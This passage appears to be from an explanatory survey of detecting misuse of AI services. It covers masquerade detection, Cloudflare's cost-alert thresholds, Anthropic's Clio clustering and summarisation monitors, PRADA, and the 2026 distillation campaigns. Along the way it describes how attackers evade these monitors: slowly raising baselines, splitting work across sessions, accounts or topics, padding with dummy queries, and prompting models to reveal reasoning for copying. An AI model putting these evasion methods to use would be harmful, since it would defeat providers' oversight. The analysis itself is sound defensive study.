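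Drift caused most of the false alarms in that test, and four users accounted for 60% of them. One of the four, User 10, switched partway through to commands that were common among the other users, so a detector trained on everyone's data attributed the new blocks to someone else. A chatbot user who starts doing what most others already do could trigger the same error.

Some later methods wait before raising an alarm. Parkhouse (2018), in *Masquerade Detection*, describes one that first labels a strange block as doubtful and treats it as an intrusion only if the previous two or three blocks were also doubtful. This should prevent a false alarm when a user has one odd afternoon. It would help less if the user had changed jobs and kept producing unusual blocks, and Schonlau and colleagues had noticed that false alarms often came in long runs.

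Other researchers addressed particular weaknesses. Salsbury, in *Masquerade detection using fortified naive Bayes*, reports that Killourhy and Maxion found "supermasqueraders", who escaped detection whichever account they were tested on. Naive Bayes failed when more than a small part of a block consisted of previously unseen commands, which is when an alarm is most justified, and a simple extra check greatly improved the results. Yung, in *Using Self-Consistent Naive-Bayes to Detect Masquerades*, gave each new block a probability of being an intrusion, updated the profile accordingly, and repeated both steps until the probabilities and the profile were consistent. Later blocks can therefore change the probability given to an earlier one. In the table that Ben Salem and colleagues compiled, Yung's method missed 25% of intruder blocks with a false alarm rate of 1.3%, the best balance of the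 eleven results listed. A decade later, *Deep Learning Approaches for Predictive Masquerade Detection* (2018) still called high accuracy with few false alarms "a big challenge".

The data were part of the difficulty. In *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, Ben Salem and Stolfo objected that the 2001 data had no command arguments, timestamps or attackers. They argued that the benchmark tested author identification, because every "intruder" was somebody doing their job. To collect new data, they gave computer science students 15 minutes at a colleague's computer and a story about why they needed to find something worth money. *Masquerade Attack Detection Using a Search-Behavior Modeling Approach* profiled how people search through files on a Windows computer and reported detecting all the masqueraders with 1.4% false positives.

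That result is much better than any on the Unix data, probably because the designers focused on one threat, as Sommer and Paxson advised. A thief who doesn't know the computer has to search it, but a colleague who already knows where the salary file is would hardly need to. Volunteers following a script may also search more eagerly than real thieves.

Recognising when someone else is using an account is only part of an AI provider's task. *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT* (2023) points out that methods for finding imitators are poorly suited to finding suspicious commands, which the account's real owner can also run.

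### Cloudflare's two-threshold rule

Cloudflare sells AI Gateway, a service through which a company can route all the requests its staff and programs send to AI models. On 5 August 2026, Cloudflare announced a new dashboard for it in *Track AI spend and catch anomalous usage with User Insights*. The dashboard compares the cost of each account's sessions with that account's past costs, whether the account belongs to a person or an agent.

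Lu, Johnson and Kumar, in *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, explain how they chose the rule. For each account, the software finds the 95th percentile of session cost over the past 30 days, which is the amount that only the dearest 5% of its sessions exceed. It also finds the 99th percentile for the whole organisation. A session raises an alert only if both of these are true:

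session cost > 2 × the user's own 95th percentile

session cost > the organisation's 99th percentile

In Cloudflare's own traffic, the great majority of sessions cost well under $10 and the organisation's 99th percentile was $200. Three invented sessions show how the rule works with that figure:

| Account | Own 95th percentile | This session | More than twice the user's own 95th percentile? | More than $200? | Alert? |
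|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $60 | $310 | Yes, above $120 | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that summarises support tickets | $4 | $48 | Yes, above $8 | No | No |
| Engineer who runs coding agents | $240 | $420 | No, below $480 | Yes | No |

The first condition alone would produce many alerts about trivial sums. Someone whose most expensive sessions normally cost four cents would trigger one by spending nine. If only the second condition applied, most alerts would concern the same few heavy users doing their usual work. The second condition also limits the number of alerts. Only about 1% of sessions can cost more than the organisation's 99th percentile, so 10,000 sessions should produce at most about 100 alerts, however costs are distributed. The Unix researchers had no such guarantee. But this limit doesn't show that any of the alerts are correct, and Lu and colleagues report neither a detection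 rate nor a false-alarm rate. They chose their thresholds from a plot of real sessions, with no known intrusions among them to check against.

The second condition also excludes some of the unusual sessions that meet the first. To show why a fixed dollar limit fails, Lu and colleagues describe an agent that always spends $5 and then has a $50 session, a tenfold jump that such a limit could miss. With Cloudflare's $200 threshold, the combined rule also misses this jump, as it does the ticket agent in the table. A thief who takes over a light user's account could run ten sessions at $190 each and spend $1,900 without an alert, because the rule scores each session separately. The user's total spending would still appear elsewhere on the dashboard, and a company can set a spending limit for each person.

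Because the 30-day window moves, a patient thief can also raise the baseline, as Axelsson warned. Suppose an account has 200 sessions a month and the 95th percentile of session cost is $150, so a session must cost more than $300 to meet the first condition. Eleven extra sessions at $290 would not trigger an alert. But they would make up just over 5% of the month's sessions, raising the 95th percentile to $290 and the alert level to $580. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but drift would then cause more false alarms.

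A cost baseline does not show what a session was for. An employee who pastes a confidential customer list into a prompt may spend only a few cents, while a developer can trigger an alert just by putting a whole codebase into every prompt when a short extract would do. Cloudflare acknowledges that the software does not determine intent or block anyone, so an administrator has to investigate.

Cloudflare plans to add some of the missing information by sorting prompts into categories such as coding and writing. Lu and colleagues suggest that a surge in coding might be acceptable from an engineer, but a similar surge in a category new to the account would not be. This resembles the uniqueness method, but uses topics instead of commands, and it would have the same weakness when somebody takes on a new kind of work.

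### Why this is easier inside a company

A company knows its employees' names, managers and jobs, and many have worked there long enough to leave a long record. Maxion and Townsend suggested adding job type and department, which an employer already knows, to the Unix data because commands alone gave too little information about a person. An administrator can also settle a false alarm easily by asking the analyst why her session cost $310, and she can reply that the quarterly figures were due.

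The company still has to know who sent each request. Max Baumgarten, a security engineer at the logistics firm Flexport, told Cloudflare that with shared API keys (the passwords programs use to reach a model) it is almost impossible to tell who is using an AI service. According to Cloudflare's dashboard documentation, *User Insights*, the software groups all requests without an identity under one anonymous user. If none of a company's requests had an identity, the anonymous user's 95th percentile would be the whole organisation's. In Cloudflare's traffic that percentile was $20, so any session above $200 would be more than twice the baseline. The first condition would then have no effect, and the rule would become a fixed limit.

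Shared accounts cause the same problem on a public chatbot. If a couple and their teenage children use one login, its history mixes tax questions, homework and song lyrics at all hours. If a stranger gets the password, a much wider range of their behaviour will look normal than it would on an account with one user. When a small business's customers all reach a model through its single API key, the mixture is even broader, and the provider may see only one account.

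The more basic problem is that new accounts have no history. Each Unix profile needed 5,000 clean commands, and a user sending the ChatGPT average of about 26 messages a week would take nearly four years to send that many. A chatbot profile could probably be built from fewer messages, because a message reveals more than a command name does. Cloudflare's documentation sets no minimum number of sessions for a new user. A provider could start new accounts from a template, as Denning proposed, but it would then be judging them by a population baseline until they had a history of their own.

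Waiting for that record doesn't help detect someone who opens an account to misuse it. Suppose a fraudster writes scam messages from his first session onwards, at about $3 a time. After a month, his 95th percentile is around $3 and his profile consists of scam messages, so the next batch looks normal. A detector that compared topics might raise its first alarm over a harmless request, such as help with a cover letter.

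Ben Salem and colleagues distinguish masqueraders from traitors, who abuse their own legitimate access and may do harm without changing their usual behaviour. Employers face both, but they usually have some record of a traitor from before the abuse began. The provider of a public chatbot often has no such record, because anyone it bans can open a new account with an empty history.

Per-user baselines are still useful on a public service for detecting when someone has stolen an account that has a long record and one regular user. The provider can also tolerate some false alarms in these cases, because it can respond by asking the user to log in again. This takes an honest user a minute, and if the login also requires a code from the owner's phone, it may stop a thief who has only the password.

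## Clio: grouping Claude conversations to find coordinated misuse

Per-user baselines give little protection against someone who runs hundreds of new accounts. To find such a network, the provider has to compare the accounts with each other. Anthropic's Clio system, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), can do this by grouping conversations with similar content.

Clio is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic built it to learn what people do with Claude without staff reading their conversations, and to find misuse that its other safeguards had missed. According to a note added to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 2026. The published figures on accuracy and cost are from 2024, when Clio ran on much older models.

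### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations and records several attributes of each, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A simple program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a Claude model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question, such as what the user is asking for. Its answer can be at most two sentences long and must not contain names, places or other proper nouns.

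One of the paper's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. A user wanted a caption for a social media clip about why local small businesses should use video marketing. The model summarised this as a request for a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses, a slightly broader topic.

A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Each list can be treated as a point in space, where summaries with similar meanings are close together even if they have few words in common.

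Clio groups these points with k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts data into a chosen number of clusters, k. It places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Suppose each summary had one number instead of 768, the numbers were 1, 2, 9, 10 and 14, and k was 2. If the centres start at 1 and 2, only the first point belongs to the first centre, and the second centre moves to 8.75, the average of the rest. The point at 2 is now nearer to the first centre, so it joins the first cluster. The centres move to 1.5 and 11, and nothing changes after that. K-means puts every point in a cluster, however badly it fits, so the point at 14 ends up with 9 and 10 although it is some way from both.

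Claude then names each cluster after reading 50 random summaries from it and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the name describes what sets the cluster apart. The caption request went into the cluster named "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".

A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also sorts them into broader ones, level by level. The number of clusters shrinks by roughly the same ratio each time:

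ratio = (clusters at the top / clusters at the bottom)^(1 / (levels − 1))

If a hierarchy has three levels, with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top, each level has (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1 times as many clusters as the level below, so the middle level has about 100. Clio grouped the caption cluster into a broader one about social media content, and grouped that into one about digital marketing. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or a map, and colour the clusters by size, growth rate or scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers.

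Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, assuming an average conversation length of 1,000 tokens. Using a cheap model to read and summarise the conversations cost $45, naming the clusters cost $3.75, and building the hierarchy cost $0.06. A person who spent one minute on each conversation would need nearly 1,700 hours to read them all.

### How accurately Clio sorts conversations

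For the main test, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics from 20 known categories. Clio formed its own clusters and then assigned each cluster to a category. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 artificial conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues blamed the drop partly on overlap between the categories and partly on Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

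Anthropic's staff also checked Clio's output on real conversations and judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out requests but usually kept the most harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

These results show that Clio is good at sorting conversations by topic, which is a different task from detecting misuse. A cluster's label can correctly describe every conversation in it without showing whether any of them broke the rules. Tamkin and colleagues did not report what share of misuse Clio finds or how often it casts suspicion on legitimate users, so its precision is unknown.

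### Claude.ai and the public datasets

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations held between 17 and 24 October 2024 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Web and mobile app development made up over 10% of the conversations, teaching and learning over 7%, and business strategy and operations nearly 6%.

The researchers also ran Clio on WildChat and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations from a site where people compare models. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in both sets and in the Claude data, but the other main uses differed. WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In LMSYS, more people were testing what the models could or would do, and one large cluster was called "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content".

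If a provider without its own logs used the public LMSYS dataset as its population baseline, a large amount of abusive content would count as normal.

Anthropic ran into a related problem in 2026, when it let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each design a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, because they could read the conversations there and check the answers. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data, which contain less casual and creative use. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the Claude conversations behind the categories.

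### Privacy protections and the safety runs

Clio has four layers of privacy protection when Anthropic uses it for research. The model that summarises a conversation leaves out private details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. The model that names the clusters is also instructed to leave out private information. Another model then reads the cluster descriptions and deletes any cluster that still contains private information.

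Anthropic tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, using a model to score how identifiable the people or organisations in them were. About 10% of the original conversations could identify an individual, a small group or a specific organisation. This fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final cluster descriptions scored close to identifiable. The test does not provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which Tamkin and colleagues thought would be difficult to give for free text.

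Outside specialists tested the protections again in 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes how a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters in the research pilot. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because its description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially in future studies.

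When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final check for private information. It presumably does this because the minimum could exclude a network of six accounts, and the check could delete a cluster whose description named a company that might be the target of a fraud. Investigators can also link the results to individual accounts, though only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

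The privacy test results therefore do not apply to the safety runs, where users have to rely mainly on Anthropic's control of access. Anthropic tells users in its help pages that it uses "a different version of Clio" for safety work. Safety runs also cover some of the API traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic, but exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements.

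### Three groups of accounts that Anthropic banned

In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce spam for search engines. Many of the accounts asked for keywords on the same topic, to help web pages rank higher in search results. Marketers often ask for such keywords, and no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But the rules prohibit coordinated abuse, so Anthropic removed the network.

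No single conversation could have revealed this kind of coordination. Suppose 300 accounts each ask for keywords about garden sheds three times a week. A content classifier would label each request harmless. A per-user baseline wouldn't flag any account either, because each one sends only a few requests a week and every request resembles the last. But Clio would give all 900 of the week's requests nearly the same summary, so their embeddings would be very close together and k-means would probably put them in one cluster. An analyst who saw 300 accounts suddenly asking about garden sheds would have good reason to check who owned the accounts.

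The cluster would not prove that the accounts were working together, because Clio would produce a similar cluster if a marketing course set 300 students the same exercise. Anthropic's investigators examined the real accounts further before deciding that they were coordinated, and Tamkin and colleagues do not say what evidence convinced them. The obvious things to compare would be sign-up times, payment methods and network addresses.

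Clio also found a large cluster of sexually explicit role-play in which many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure. The individual conversations broke the rules, so a content classifier could have flagged them. Anthropic does not usually ban an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. A topic summary alone would not have shown the shared structure, but analysts can have Clio describe other features of each conversation, such as how the user writes prompts.

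In another case, several accounts were producing a large amount of suspicious traffic, and investigators found that their owners were reselling access to Claude without permission. It is less clear how much the clustering helped here, because the provider's metadata would have shown the volume of traffic without any analysis of the conversations.

Several of these groups varied their wording enough to evade tools that compare exact text, but Clio could still group their requests because it compares meanings. However, these cases are successes that Anthropic chose to publish. It has not said how many other clusters its investigators examined and found to be innocent, or how long they spent on them.

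A network can also be too small for Clio to detect. The cost estimate assumed an average of 100 conversations per cluster. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 50, the sample would include about 18 of the 900 requests about garden sheds, and k-means might merge them into a much larger cluster of ordinary marketing work. The network's owner could make this more likely by splitting the requests between sheds, cat food and car insurance. Anthropic keeps the values of k it uses secret because an attacker could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity would go undetected.

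### New features and elections

Clio forms its clusters from current conversations, so it can group a new kind of use as soon as enough people take it up. This makes it useful after a launch, when old logs are a poor guide to normal use.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by itself. The company had tested the feature for risks beforehand but did not expect to have anticipated every one, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. The safety team used the results to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts.

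Before the US elections that November, a Claude model picked out conversations related to American politics or voting, and Clio then clustered them. This filtering should raise the base rate of election misuse in the sample, although many of the clusters were still harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Staff examined the more worrying clusters, sometimes by running Clio again or reading a limited number of conversations. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules prohibited even though campaigns do it openly.

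Clio can form clusters without a record of earlier use, but the analyst still needs some idea of what is normal to decide which clusters are suspicious. Tamkin and colleagues do not describe a score or threshold for this decision, so the baseline seems to be partly the analyst's own sense of what is normal. For the election runs, the analyst also had to know the rules, because a cluster about campaign leaflets would not be surprising or obviously harmful in October of an election year.

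### Checking Anthropic's safety classifiers

Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its existing content classifiers. A Claude model rated 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none.

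A correlation of 0.71 means that one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50). Agreement on individual conversations may well be weaker, because averaging over a cluster hides many differences between them. The clusters where the measures disagree are more useful than the correlation, because they show where the classifiers are probably wrong. The classifiers are probably producing false positives in clusters that they often flag but the model rates as harmless, and missing misuse in clusters that they rarely flag but the model rates as worrying.

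The classifiers flagged too many conversations in several harmless clusters. They often flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details and Anthropic prohibits using Claude to track people. They also flagged programming questions related to security or networking, and conversations about choosing profile pictures. In conversations about the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons, they flagged discussion of characters' combat statistics, which are mostly about weapons, attacks and damage.

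The classifiers also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked Claude to translate it. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Claude may have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed.

For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct. This was reasonable because the ratings had matched staff judgements fairly well on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84). But the method only finds errors where the model's ratings differ from the classifiers' results. If both rated a toxicologist's legitimate questions as harmful, the comparison would count her cluster as correctly flagged.

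### Intent, rare acts and enforcement

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends. A person may lie about the purpose of a request, or spread a harmful project over several models so that no provider sees enough to recognise it. Clio also finds patterns only across many conversations, so it isn't useful for detecting a single case of extreme misuse. If one person in a large sample asked for help with a weapon, k-means would put the request in the nearest cluster, perhaps one about chemistry homework, and the label would describe the homework. People may therefore be misusing the service even when Clio shows no worrying cluster.

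Anthropic said in 2024 that it did not automatically act against accounts based on clusters alone. Members of its safety team first read the conversations and looked into the accounts. The 3% error in cluster assignments is one argument for this policy. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, about 30 would not clearly belong there, and an automatic ban would remove their users too.

Anthropic also warned the researchers in the 2026 pilot that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", because its instructions to Claude slightly favour labels that clearly describe harm. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias helps investigators who would rather read some harmless conversations than miss a harmful one, but it makes the labels poor evidence against any particular user.

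Cluster sizes are also unreliable as a baseline. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a topic that seems to double in a week may only have been clustered differently. About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but Clio puts each conversation in a single cluster. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

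*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes another Anthropic method, for detecting misuse by a single account. A model summarises each of a user's interactions with Claude in a few hundred tokens, then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on what the user is doing. The report assigns a level of harm and cites specific interactions, which a reviewer can check along with a random sample of others.

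This method can reveal harm that builds up over many innocent steps. One request to click a website button could come from someone testing the site, but thousands of similar clicks on advertisements suggest fraud. The model can also flag behaviour its instructions do not mention, as it once did with attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Human reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of individual interactions accurate enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues gave no such figure for the reports on whole accounts, which they found harder to evaluate.

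In a report on malicious uses of Claude, Anthropic (2025) said that using Clio and hierarchical summarisation alongside its classifiers had helped it find and ban the accounts in its case studies. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) adds that the company's investigators compare signs of abuse, such as unusual spikes in an account's activity, with typical patterns of use. This is anomaly detection in Denning's sense, but Anthropic does not say how large a spike must be to count as unusual or how many turn out to be harmless.

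## Copying a model through its API: query tests and the campaigns disclosed in 2026

Some of the coordinated accounts that Anthropic looks for belong to people who want to copy Claude. To copy a model through its API, they send it many questions, save the answers and train a second model to answer the same way. Chatbot developers call this distillation, and they often do it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Researchers who study simpler models call the unauthorised kind model extraction. They have tried to detect it on services that do one narrow task, where ordinary use is much easier to describe than on a general-purpose chatbot.

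### How PRADA tests a client's queries

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector for models that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. They tested it on two image classifiers. One sorted handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, into 10 classes, and the other sorted traffic signs from GTSRB, a German collection, into 43.

A typical attacker sends the classifier a few real images and trains a rough copy on its answers. He then alters the images by small, calculated amounts and sends them again to find the points where the answer changes. Because he controls the size of each alteration, the distances between his images cluster around a few values. Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary client's images to roughly follow a bell curve, as distances between random points in a box do.

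PRADA handles each client separately, in four steps:

1. The classifier assigns the new image to a class, such as the digit 7.
2. PRADA compares pixels to measure the distance between this image and the most similar 7 it has stored for that client, and adds the result to a list.
3. If the distance is above a cut-off, PRADA stores the new image as well. The cut-off is the mean of these distances among the stored 7s minus one standard deviation, and it can only rise.
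4. Once the list has more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest fit a bell curve.

For the last step it uses the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, W:

W = (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)² / sum of (x − mean)²

The x's are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, and the a's are fixed constants that depend only on how many distances there are. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means a poor fit. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold that the operator sets.

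Five invented distances illustrate the calculation. For five values, the constants are −0.6646, −0.2413, 0, 0.2413 and 0.6646. If a client's distances are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the numerator is 9.87 and the denominator is 10, so W is 0.99. If they are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the numerator is 11.04 and the denominator is 20, so W is 0.55. With so few values, chance alone can change W a lot, which is why PRADA waits for more than 100.

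### PRADA's results on digits and traffic signs

To measure false positives, Juuti and colleagues simulated 30 ordinary clients, who each sent 6,000 images. Some sent images from MNIST or GTSRB, while others sent digits from the US Postal Service, Belgian traffic signs or random pixels. The team split each client's queries into 120 runs of 50 and counted a false positive whenever a run set off at least one alarm. They also simulated a self-driving car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches.

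They then ran four attacks. Two of them, Tramer and Papernot, came from earlier papers and are named after the lead researchers. The team designed the other two, T-RND and COLOR. T-RND alters each image towards a randomly chosen class, and COLOR changes the image's colours at random.

| Classifier | Threshold for W | False-positive rate | Tramer: queries before detection | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
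|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | Not run |
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not run |
| Signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, without the car | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from real or random images to calculated ones. He switched after 100 queries on digits and 430 on signs, or after 5,000 in the Tramer attack. Blocking him at query 130 would have been too late to protect most of the digit model. With the T-RND team's training method, a copy trained on the 100 real digits alone scored 83% for agreement with the original, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. The sign model was harder to copy, and the equivalent score was only 32%.

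The car was the hardest case because its 30 photographs of one sign are very similar to each other and very different from those of the next sign, so the distances don't fit a bell curve. A threshold of 0.94 detects T-RND but produces many false alarms for the car, while a threshold of 0.87 avoids those false alarms but misses T-RND. The operator therefore has to know whether cars use the service before choosing a threshold. The 0.6% in the table is the rate per run of 50 queries, so a client who sent 6,000 queries would have about 0.7 flagged runs on average.

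PRADA needs little information about ordinary use. It can start testing a new client after about 100 queries and makes no assumption about which images people will send. The operator can set the threshold from a trial period with only legitimate queries. PRADA does have to store many of each client's images. When an ordinary client sent 6,000 MNIST digits, it stored about 3,400 of them. Juuti and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the threshold could evade PRADA by adding dummy queries to restore the bell curve, but would need at least three to ten dummies for every useful query. In one case, 1,600 attack queries needed 14,274 dummies.

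The attacker could avoid most of this burden by opening more accounts, because PRADA examines one client at a time. If he divided 102,400 queries among 1,035 accounts, each would send about 99, too few for the test to start. Later work found other ways attackers could defeat such tests, and *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to several newer kinds of copying.

### Copying and ordinary use of a chatbot

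A chatbot has no fixed classes, but its provider could still use embeddings like those in Clio to measure how far apart prompts are in meaning. The distances would be hard to interpret because innocent requests can also bunch together, as in the car example. An insurer that puts 10,000 claims through the same prompt template would produce such a cluster.

The wording of the requests isn't enough to identify copying either. The *Issue Brief* published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on 23 February 2026 lists common ways of copying a chatbot. Some attackers ask the model to write out its chain of thought, the steps of reasoning that lead to an answer, because these make good training data. Others ask it to criticise somebody else's reasoning, or to mark answers and explain the marks. They may also collect its responses to chosen prompts as training examples, or train their own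 model until a third program can't distinguish the two models' answers.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, all of these methods also have benign uses, which makes detection technically very difficult. A maths teacher wants worked solutions, and a company with a customer-service bot may well pay a stronger model to mark the bot's replies. Their prompts could be identical to those of a rival laboratory trying to copy the model. The laboratory differs in what it does with the answers afterwards, on computers the provider can't see.

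### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February

Anthropic published its first detailed accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), on the same day as the brief. It accused three Chinese AI companies of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and over 150,000 (about 1% of the total) to DeepSeek.

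Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

The 16 million exchanges came from 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. An average ChatGPT user in July 2025 would have taken six months to send that many messages, but a program connected to an API could do it in an afternoon. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns, so outsiders can't calculate a daily rate. The average also hides large differences. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so if that means fewer than 1,000, each one averaged more than 3,400 exchanges.

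Still, 670 exchanges would not make an API account unusual, and most of the evidence was in what the accounts had in common. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete, transparent reasoning. Many legitimate customers write prompts like this, but in the campaigns hundreds of accounts together sent variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

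Repetition alone is ambiguous, because a popular prompt from a blog post can also reach thousands of accounts. But the blog's readers would pay with their own cards and work at different times. In the DeepSeek case, Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic thought the operators were spreading the work over many accounts to get more done and avoid detection. Because these clues come from different kinds of data, together they are much stronger evidence than three alarms about volume.

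A provider can check payments and timing without reading prompts, but it needs the text, or at least a summary or fingerprint of it, to find the repetition. Per-user baselines would have helped little against accounts opened to copy the model.

### Unusual traffic and the people behind it

The evidence that the traffic was unusual is separate from the evidence that named a company. Anthropic described both for each campaign, though in very different amounts of detail:

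| Company | What stood out in the traffic | What connected it to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; prompts asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Heavy use for agents, coding and computer vision; later, attempts to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Varied account types made the coordination harder to see | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
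| MiniMax | Heavy use for coding and tools; nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the metadata, so outsiders can't check them.

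The MiniMax row shows why the two questions need separate answers. Ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it comes out, so a sudden switch is weak evidence of misuse, though it is stronger evidence if thousands of supposedly unrelated accounts switch together. The match with MiniMax's product plans helps identify the customer, but it would not be suspicious if the customer were allowed to use Claude.

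The users' identity also helped to establish that they had broken the rules. Anthropic's regional restrictions exclude companies in China, whatever prompts they send. An American start-up that sent the same prompts under its own name would not have broken those restrictions, and whether it broke the terms of service could depend on what it did with the answers. Unusual traffic gave Anthropic a reason to investigate, and the investigation found fraud and prohibited customers, which are easier to prove than an intention to train a model.

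### Later campaigns in 2026

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports the figures from the letter: more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), adds further campaigns and gives several of them both a number of accounts and a number of days. These allow a rough daily average for each account, which the February disclosure did not:

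| Campaign, as Anthropic attributed it | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
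| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |

The Zhipu average assumes that all of those exchanges went through the 273 accounts. Even allowing for errors in assumptions like that, the rates differ by a factor of more than 100, so no per-account limit would have worked for all five campaigns. A limit of 50 requests a day would have missed the average Moonshot, Xiaomi or spring Alibaba account, but it would have stopped the hypothetical programmer who sends 90 a day for her job.

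The Moonshot case is the hardest to detect by comparison with normal use. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from customers of its own Kimi model to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If so, the requests came from real people with real tasks, and their content would look mostly normal. The accounts also sent few requests, at six a day each. The remaining clues would be in the metadata, such as how someone had opened and paid for 5,380 accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

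A laboratory can also buy transcripts of a model's conversations instead of sending requests itself, so there is no new traffic to detect. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

Alibaba's campaign was easier to recognise in one respect, because its software added a fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning inside text tags. Once investigators know such a prompt, they can use it as a signature without a baseline. But one laboratory tested its methods first, sending more than 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger attack.

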